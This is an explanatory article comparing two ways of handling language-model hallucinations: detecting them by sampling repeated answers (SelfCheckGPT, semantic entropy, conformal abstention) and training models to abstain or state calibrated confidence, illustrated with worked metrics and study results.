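# Detecting hallucinations by repeated sampling versus training language models to abstain

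## What hallucination, calibration and abstention mean

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Likely text is often true, but a model with no reliable information on a subject can still produce a fluent, specific and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Academic groups have mostly tried to detect hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers, while AI companies have mostly described ways of training the model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure.

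Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Somebody could have kept those dates from a reader at either of two points. One is the moment of use. Software around the model puts the question several times, finds three different dates, and then withholds the answer, attaches a warning or looks the date up. The model itself stays as it was. Software of this kind is a sampling-based detector, and the degree to which the repeated answers agree is the model's self-consistency. The other point comes earlier, when the developer can change the model so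 that it produces "I don't know" on the first and only try. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, sort methods along much the same line, by whether they act during training or when a finished model produces a response. (A further remedy, grounding, can enter at either point: the system bases its answer on supplied or retrieved documents and checks the answer against them.)

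In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training, the stage that matters most here, then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Typically, people or other models grade its responses, and the training makes highly graded kinds of response more common. If the graders grade "I don't know" higher than a wrong date, the model can learn to answer "I don't know".

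### Kinds of wrong answer

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. This excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and the events of a novel, which are not presented as true. Writers disagree about how much weight to give "presents as true". In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give it nearly all the weight. They treat a wrong date with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider, and count only confident errors as hallucinations. Other writers use the word for almost any mistake.

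Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, think that the broad use of "hallucination" groups together errors with different causes. They distinguish one kind of hallucination, the confabulation, whose content is arbitrary and so changes when someone asks the same question again. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. The only difference between the two runs is the random seed, the number that starts the random draws by which the model picks among likely words.

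A consistent error is one the model repeats every time it is asked, so repeated sampling doesn't reveal it. This may happen when the training text repeats a popular misconception often enough. Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish two other kinds of error, systematic failures of reasoning and false statements that a model produces because training rewarded them.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) turns the idea into a procedure. The experimenters take the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the likeliest next word, and draw 15 more answers with some randomness. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 others mean the same thing as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Under this strict rule, an error that recurs in 14 of the 15 draws counts as inconsistent, although a detector that looks for disagreement would find very little. It seems better to think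 of confabulations and consistent errors as the two ends of a scale.

Two answers can mean the same thing but share few words, as "1 October 1998" and "the first of October, 1998" do. Researchers therefore often use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, and treat two answers as equivalent when each implies the other. Semantic entropy, the best-known sampling measure, relies on grouping answers this way.

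Abstention means declining to answer. Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum, with "I don't know" at one end and partial abstentions, such as a refusal followed by a guess, in the middle. In their scheme, a system should abstain if the question has no answer, if the model's confidence is too low, or if answering would conflict with human values. This definition is broader than the one needed to compare detection with training. A refusal to help with a weapon, for example, counts as an abstention but doesn't show whether the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. The condition that matters for hallucination is low confidence, and applying it requires a measure of confidence.

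### Calibration and ranking

Such a measure can be the share of repeated answers that agree, or the probability that the model assigned to its own words, if the system exposes it. The model can also state its confidence in its answer, as in "I'm 70% sure", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Any of these measures should have two separate properties.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then 80 of them should be right. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

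$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) borrow an older comparison with weather forecasting in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Nobody can check that condition exactly with a finite number of answers, so researchers approximate. They sort the answers into M bins by confidence, work out for each bin the share of right answers and the average confidence, and take the gap between the two. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

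$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 35 are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.8 − 0.9| and |0.7 − 0.6|, so the ECE is 0.10. If all 100 answers go in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE drops to zero because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes ECE for this dependence on the choice of bins, and adds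 that a single wildly wrong prediction may barely change it.

A detector should also rank answers well, giving wrong answers riskier scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A tie counts as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). A detector that scores answers at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

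The example above has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 600 pairs and the two tie in 925, so the AUROC is (600 + 462.5)/1,875, or about 0.57, barely better than chance. The developer could fix the calibration by relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 and every 0.6 as 0.7. The ECE would then be zero if the two groups stayed in separate bins, but the AUROC would still be 0.57 because the order of the answers would not change.

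A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate its correct answers from its errors, and vice versa. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches confidence 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the reverse, a system that scores every positive case slightly above 0.5 and every negative case slightly below it. The scores rank the cases perfectly, but as probabilities they are off by about 0.5.

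Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC because verbalized confidence often runs on a skewed scale and agreement among a handful of answers can take only a few values. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) prefers calibration, judging AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. The choice depends largely on who uses the score, since a reader who sees "70% sure" needs calibration, while software that must choose which answers to withhold needs ranking. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Given some questions with known answers, a developer can often improve calibration afterwards; Guo and colleagues do it for image and text classifiers by adjusting a single parameter. Changing the scores while keeping their order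 cannot raise the AUROC, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also points out, so better ranking requires new information about which answers are wrong.

### One hundred questions, scored three ways

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, answers 25 wrongly and declines 15.

Its error rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 25%.

Its hallucination rate is much higher. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, divide the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. That gives 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5%. The rate measures what happens when the model lacks the right answer: how often does it produce a wrong one instead of declining? (Their denominator also includes partially correct answers, of which this example has none.)

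Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, or 60 − 25 = 35. Abstentions count as zero. Jackson and colleagues introduced this measure as the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the benchmark, calls it net score. Wen and colleagues' survey expresses it as a fraction and calls it effective reliability.

Suppose the model becomes more cautious and declines 15 of the 25 questions it used to get wrong and 5 of the 60 it used to get right. It now gets 55 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 35. The error rate falls to 10%, the hallucination rate falls to 10/45, or 22.2%, and the net score rises to 45. But accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls from 60% to 55%.

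The table adds three other ways in which the same model could have held back.

| Behaviour | Right / wrong / declined | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score | Questions answered | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 / 25 / 15 | 25% | 62.5% | 35 | 85% | 70.6% |
| Also declines 15 wrong and 5 right | 55 / 10 / 35 | 10% | 22.2% | 45 | 65% | 84.6% |
| Also declines a fifth of its answers at random | 48 / 20 / 32 | 20% | 38.5% | 28 | 68% | 70.6% |
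| Also declines exactly the 25 wrong | 60 / 0 / 40 | 0% | 0% | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| Declines everything | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | none given |

In the random case, the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong, yet its error rate and hallucination rate both fall. A fall in either rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognizing the gaps in its knowledge. The net score gets worse, dropping from 35 to 28, because this model's answers are right more often than not, so discarding them at random loses more points than it saves.

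The hallucination rate can also mislead in the other direction. If the original model learned the answers to the 15 questions it declined, it would have 75 right and 25 wrong. Its error rate would stay at 25% and its net score would rise to 50, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%.

Sources also use the term differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper with the birthday example, uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the error rate over all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another benchmark, excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two hallucination rates. For the original model in the table, the first convention gives 25%, the second 29.4%, and that of Jackson and colleagues 62.5%. Hallucination rates from two sources can't be meaningfully compared without checking what each was divided by.

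### Answering more or answering better

The last two columns of the table trade off against each other. The share of questions answered is the coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual formal setup, in which each question gets an uncertainty score and the system answers if the score is at or below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage. Whether it also makes the remaining answers more accurate depends on how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones. With an AUROC of 1, the system can drop all 25 errors and keep every right answer. If the scores carry no information, it loses coverage without becoming more accurate, as in the random case. The cautious model in the second row lies between these cases. If we treat its choice to withhold 20 of the original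 85 answers as a crude two-level risk score, the AUROC of that score is about 0.76.

The best threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the net score, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Only 5 of the 20 answers that the cautious model withheld were right, so each had been losing half a point on average, and withholding them added 10 points. The operator can set the threshold at 0.5 if the confidence scores are well calibrated, but needs a set of questions with known answers to find the right threshold if the scores only rank answers well by how likely they are to be right.

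A detector applied at the time of use lets whoever runs the system choose the cutoff, and they might accept more risk in a trivia game than in a pharmacy. Post-training tends to build a cutoff into the model, which makes it equally cautious with every user. The model could still adjust if the question stated how errors and abstentions will be scored, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric.

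## The case for detecting hallucinations by sampling several answers

The main reason proponents give for preferring sampling-based detection is that anyone who can query a model can use it. They can ask the same question, say, ten times and compare the answers, with no need for labelled errors, retraining or a reference document.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) contrasts sampling several answers with methods that train a model to state its confidence in words, or train a predictor on the model's internal states. Those methods need labelled answers for each task and seem to become unreliable on questions unlike those in the training set. They can also require so much computing power that Kuhn and colleagues lacked the hardware to reproduce one of them. Farquhar and colleagues extend the argument to errors that nobody has recognized yet. A trained detector learns what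 past errors looked like, so it works only if future errors look similar and if the people labelling the past ones spotted them. Sampling, by contrast, can reveal disagreement between answers even when nobody knows which answer is right.

Proponents of sampling also object to the other remedies. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) point out in *SelfCheckGPT* that a database can only confirm or refute what it covers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can make it too cautious and may generalize poorly. Sampling requires extra computation, but in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Yarin Gal, a co-author of both papers on semantic entropy, calls this "a small price to pay" where reliability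 matters.

### Checking a passage against other versions of itself

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, is based on the observation that a language model spreads probability over more words when it is uncertain. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned him often. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and the model may pick a different one on each run. A detector could measure this uncertainty from the probabilities, but ChatGPT did not show them to users at the time. Sampling several answers reveals some of the same information through text alone.

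The procedure begins with the response that the user will see, which the model generates with the randomness turned off. Software then sends the same request 20 more times with the randomness turned on. It compares each sentence of the main response with each of the 20 samples and averages the results into a score, which for most variants runs from 0 (well supported) to 1 (probably invented). Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison:

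- BERTScore, a measure of sentence similarity, finds the closest sentence in each sample. The less similar these are on average, the higher the score.
- A question-writing model turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A second model answers them from the main response and then from each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches.
- A simple word count across the samples and the main response flags a sentence if it contains a word that hardly ever appears in them.
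- An entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- A language model receives the sentence and one sample, and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, so 15 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers give a score of 0.75.

For the test, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators rated 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences seriously inaccurate, 33.1% slightly inaccurate and 27.0% accurate.

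The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are correctly flagged as the detector flags more sentences. Random flagging scores the base rate, which is 73.0 for false sentences. The last column is the correlation between a method's score for a whole passage and the annotators' score, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with annotators |
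|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's probabilities, averaged over the sentence | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's probability for the least likely word | 87.5 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, sentence similarity | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
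| SelfCheckGPT, language model as judge | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

The last two variants clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities, even though the detector uses only text. The other three don't beat the least-likely-word method at finding false sentences, so much depends on how well the answers are compared. The score of 93.4 is also less impressive than it looks, because so many sentences in the data are false. In a harder test, Manakul and colleagues dropped the passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented and searched the rest for seriously inaccurate sentences. The best variant scored 53.2, against 29.7 for random flagging and 38.9 for the best score from GPT-3's probabilities.

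They also tried replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which raised the best variant's correlation with the annotators from 78.3 to 85.9. Samples are therefore worse evidence than a reference text, but a fairly good substitute when none exists.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy deals more directly with the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all are equally likely. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, even though the model now gives Paris a 90%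 probability. Semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because it groups answers with the same meaning.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member each imply the other, and otherwise it starts a new group. The entailment model sees the question too, since the bare word "Paris" implies nothing about France until one knows what it answers.
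3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives p(c), the probability of meaning c.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

5. If H is above a chosen threshold, treat the answer as a likely confabulation.

Step 3 requires the probability of each sampled answer, which many commercial systems do not reveal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also propose a discrete version, in which p(c) is simply the share of samples that fall into group c. Suppose ten samples form groups of seven, two and one. Then

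$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Five groups of two give ln 5, or 1.61. Ten agreeing answers give 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum of 2.30. A threshold of 1 would let the first set of answers through and stop the second.

Zero here means only that the ten samples showed no disagreement. The discrete version tends to be too low because it leaves out meanings that the model would produce only in a longer run. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on five models and proposed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they missed from the number they recorded only once. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, one meaning appears only once, so the standard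 ecological formula estimates about 3.3 meanings in total, compared with the three observed.

For the version that uses probabilities, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) estimated the entropy by averaging −log p(c) over the groups, with equal weight for each. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, call that formula incorrect, and they appear to be right. For two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 version weights each group by its probability. They say they switched because it gave much better results, and they regard the two estimators as equal in expectation. That would be true if the 2023 formula averaged over samples, but as published it averages over groups.

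Grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Because the year does not imply the full date, the detector put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. It made the opposite mistake when it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. Such mistakes seem fairly rare on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found their entailment model was right about 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied paragraph.

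The main experiments used OPT, a family of openly available models, in sizes up to 30 billion parameters. The largest model answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Its ten answers to each question contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. On CoQA, the scores were 0.66 for counting and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

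### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues then ran a larger test, published in *Nature*. They used five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school mathematics (SVAMP). Some of these sets normally come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

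The six models tested were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 test questions from each set in full sentences. For each question, it gave one answer with little randomness, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answer, and ten answers with more randomness, which were used to calculate the entropy. GPT-3.5 was the entailment model.

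The experiments compared semantic entropy with three other detectors. Naive entropy is calculated over the word sequences without grouping them by meaning. P(True) uses a prompt that contains a list of the model's own sampled answers, up to 20 examples with known outcomes, and a question about whether the most likely answer is true. The probability the model gives to "true" is the confidence score. Embedding regression uses a simple classifier, trained on questions with known answers, to predict from the model's final internal state whether the model will answer correctly.

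| Detector | Needs questions with known answers | Average AUROC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 |
| P(True) | A few, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | No | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Yes, for training | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Embedding regression did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, which supports the claim that sampling generalizes better to new tasks. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one.

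These figures cover all wrong answers, including consistent errors that sampling cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a leading kind of error, because embedding regression did worse even though it could in principle detect other kinds. This second inference is weaker, because a simple classifier trained on a few hundred examples may do badly for many reasons, regardless of the mix of errors.

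In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, Karin Verspoor criticised the heavy use of language models as judges, writing that evaluating such a method with another language model "does seem circular, and might be biased". Farquhar and colleagues had compared the automatic judgements with human ones and found good agreement. This addresses much of the concern for short factual answers, but less of it for text on which people would also disagree.

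The models in both studies are several generations old. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) report in *From Tokens to Semantics* that standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets on OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4, partly because the samples often formed a single group. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) also found in *OpenHalDet* that the effectiveness of 16 detectors depended on the task and the model.

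### Splitting a biography into claims

A paragraph contains many claims, and two good paragraphs on the same subject can contain different ones. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The two sentences differ in meaning, but the model's confidence in both facts may be high.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from each claim to questions it could answer. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims and writes six such questions for each one. The original model then answers each question three times without seeing the claim. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy over those three answers plus the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. The score is low if the model would make the same claim again, and tends to be higher if the claim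 was an arbitrary invention, because the new answers tend to disagree with it. If more than half of the answers to a question contain phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", the software sets the entropy for that question to its maximum.

They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than an adapted P(True) and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the system had discarded the riskiest 20% of claims. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The experiment shows that the approach can work on longer text, but with so few people and claims, it gives little evidence of how well the approach would do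 on other subjects.

### From a score to a decision to abstain

A detector produces only a score, and the operator must decide how high it has to be before the system declines to answer. Farquhar and colleagues use rejection accuracy to measure the benefit of declining. This is the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system refuses the most uncertain ones. They average it over all possible cutoffs, which allows a fair comparison of detectors but does not identify a cutoff for the operator to use.

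Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues supply one. They also question whether entropy is the right score for this decision, because it describes the spread of all the answers and not the one the user will see. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80 whether the system returns an answer from the largest group or the single answer that matches no other. They prefer to count how many other samples match the returned answer, which gives six for an answer from the largest group and zero for the single one.

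In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro answered each question once with the randomness turned off and ten times with it turned on. It then rated how similar each of the ten answers was to the first, given the question, and the score was the number that matched. The system answered if the score was at least a threshold λ and otherwise abstained.

To set λ, they use conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn a score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. The operator picks a tolerable error rate α and collects n calibration questions with known answers. For each possible λ, L(λ) is the share of those questions that the system would answer wrongly. The operator then chooses the smallest λ for which

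$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Multiplying the rule by n + 1 shows that the number of wrong answers plus one must not exceed α(n + 1). With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may get at most nine wrong. Adding one in effect counts the next, unseen question as an error. If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the expected error rate is at most α. This bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a cutoff that is too loose.

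The rule needs a minimum number of calibration questions. With a target of 5% and only 10 or 15 questions, the term 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds the target, so the system declined every question. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when somebody could have been somewhere) and 800 for TriviaQA. "Expected matches" is a variant in which the model estimates the number of matches in a single step, and the score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. "Answer probability" needs no sampling. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

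| Dataset and target | Score | Error rate | Questions declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matches | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected matches | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Answer probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matches | 0% | 100% | none given |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected matches | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
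| TriviaQA, 10% | Answer probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Every row meets its target. Compared with the answer probability, the sampling scores declined far fewer questions on Temporal Sequences, where some answers are long, but did worse on TriviaQA, where answers are short. On TriviaQA, the plain match count met the target only by declining every question. Apparently, about a tenth of all questions or more got wrong answers with ten matches out of ten, so even the strictest cutoff that allowed any answers let too many errors through. No choice of λ can separate these consistent errors from right answers with ten matches.

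A system can meet a limit on its error rate simply by answering fewer questions, so the limit can mean little to a reader, as the last column shows. With expected matches on TriviaQA, about a fifth of the answers the system gave were wrong. Under a looser target of 20%, it declined only 11.5% of questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. This difference may be noise, since the test set had only 200 questions, but the stricter target clearly didn't make the answers much more accurate.

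A more recent rule, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), limits the error rate among the answers given. It works with any uncertainty score, including semantic entropy. For each cutoff, it computes a cautious upper estimate of that error rate from the calibration questions, and it picks the most permissive cutoff whose estimate meets the target. Xu and colleagues seek to guarantee both how often the system answers and how often those answers are right. They derive confidence from the model's internal states and report that 75% of the answers given were correct.

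All these guarantees also depend on how accurately the answers are graded. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used an automatic matcher to decide which answers were right, and checked its decisions by hand on 100 answers from each dataset. They calculated that the true error rate on Temporal Sequences could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate, so a 5% target guarantees only that the true rate is at most 10%.

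Part of the original case for sampling was that semantic entropy can rank answers without labelled examples. Conformal abstention needs them to set a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate, and they must be the kind of question the system will face in use. If users start asking about something else, the guarantee no longer holds. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its cutoffs on held-out questions and claims no formal guarantee. Still, a few hundred labelled questions are far fewer than most training methods need, and the operator can replace the labelled set when users' questions change, without changing the model.

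## The case for training models to abstain and to state their confidence

A sampling-based detector needs several answers to every question, but a model trained to write "I don't know" or "60% sure" needs to answer only once. The model can also specify which part of an answer is uncertain, for example that the year of an event is well established but the month is a guess, whereas a detector returns only a score. Because training changes the model itself, every product that uses the model gets this behaviour, including products whose developers never thought about hallucinations.

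Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) add in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that stated confidence works for any system that produces text, even if its probabilities are unavailable, and that people without technical knowledge can ask for it in their own words. But none of this helps unless a model contains usable information about which of its answers are right.

### Predicting which questions a model can answer

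In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for that information in models built by Anthropic. They started with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and the model chose that option too rarely.

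They then trained models to estimate the probability of answering a question correctly before attempting it. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". The training had three steps:

1. The model answers each training question 30 times with the randomness turned on.
2. Software checks the answers against the known right one. If 20 are right and 10 are wrong, the question enters the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
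3. The model, with a small extra output attached, learns to predict the label from the question alone.

After training, the model estimates in one step what share of 30 samples would be right. The developer does the repeated sampling once, during training, instead of for every question a user asks.

The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions that the largest model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The second column gives results after training on trivia alone, and the third gives results after training on the first four kinds of question together.

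| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia clearly helped the model on other tasks, but much less than training on those tasks did. Calibration transferred worse than ranking. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything.

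A model could also predict which questions it will answer correctly by learning which ones are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects at least some information about that particular model.

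Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as part of its answers to arithmetic questions. They labelled each training answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They acknowledge that this is crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplication wrong. After training the model on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, they tested it on other kinds of arithmetic.

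The results were mixed. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the mean squared error between GPT-3's stated confidence and the outcome was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability it gave to its own answer and 0.341 for a fixed confidence on every question. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had an error of 0.155, no better than the fixed value (0.153) and worse than the answer's probability (0.104).

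### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave developers another reason to train models to state their confidence. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but post-training made the match significantly worse. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this happens because pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, while reinforcement learning from human ratings pushes probability towards whichever answer people prefer, even if the model has weak grounds for it.

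How much post-training damages calibration seems to depend on the method. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of a model trained on human ratings by flattening its probabilities with one fixed adjustment. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that, in one model family, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite of the GPT-4 result. Post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions at every size tested. So post-training can harm or improve calibration, and much may depend on what it rewards.

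Developers might also skip training and ask the model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues compared this on five chat models with a sampling method, which drew ten answers to each question, returned the most common one and used its share of the ten as the confidence. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

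| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated with four guesses, keeping the likeliest | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for several guesses helped most on the harder datasets, perhaps because the model had to produce alternatives before stating its confidence. The improvement was mainly in calibration. Stated confidence was about as good as sampling at identifying answers to withhold on TriviaQA and SciQ, and better on TruthfulQA.

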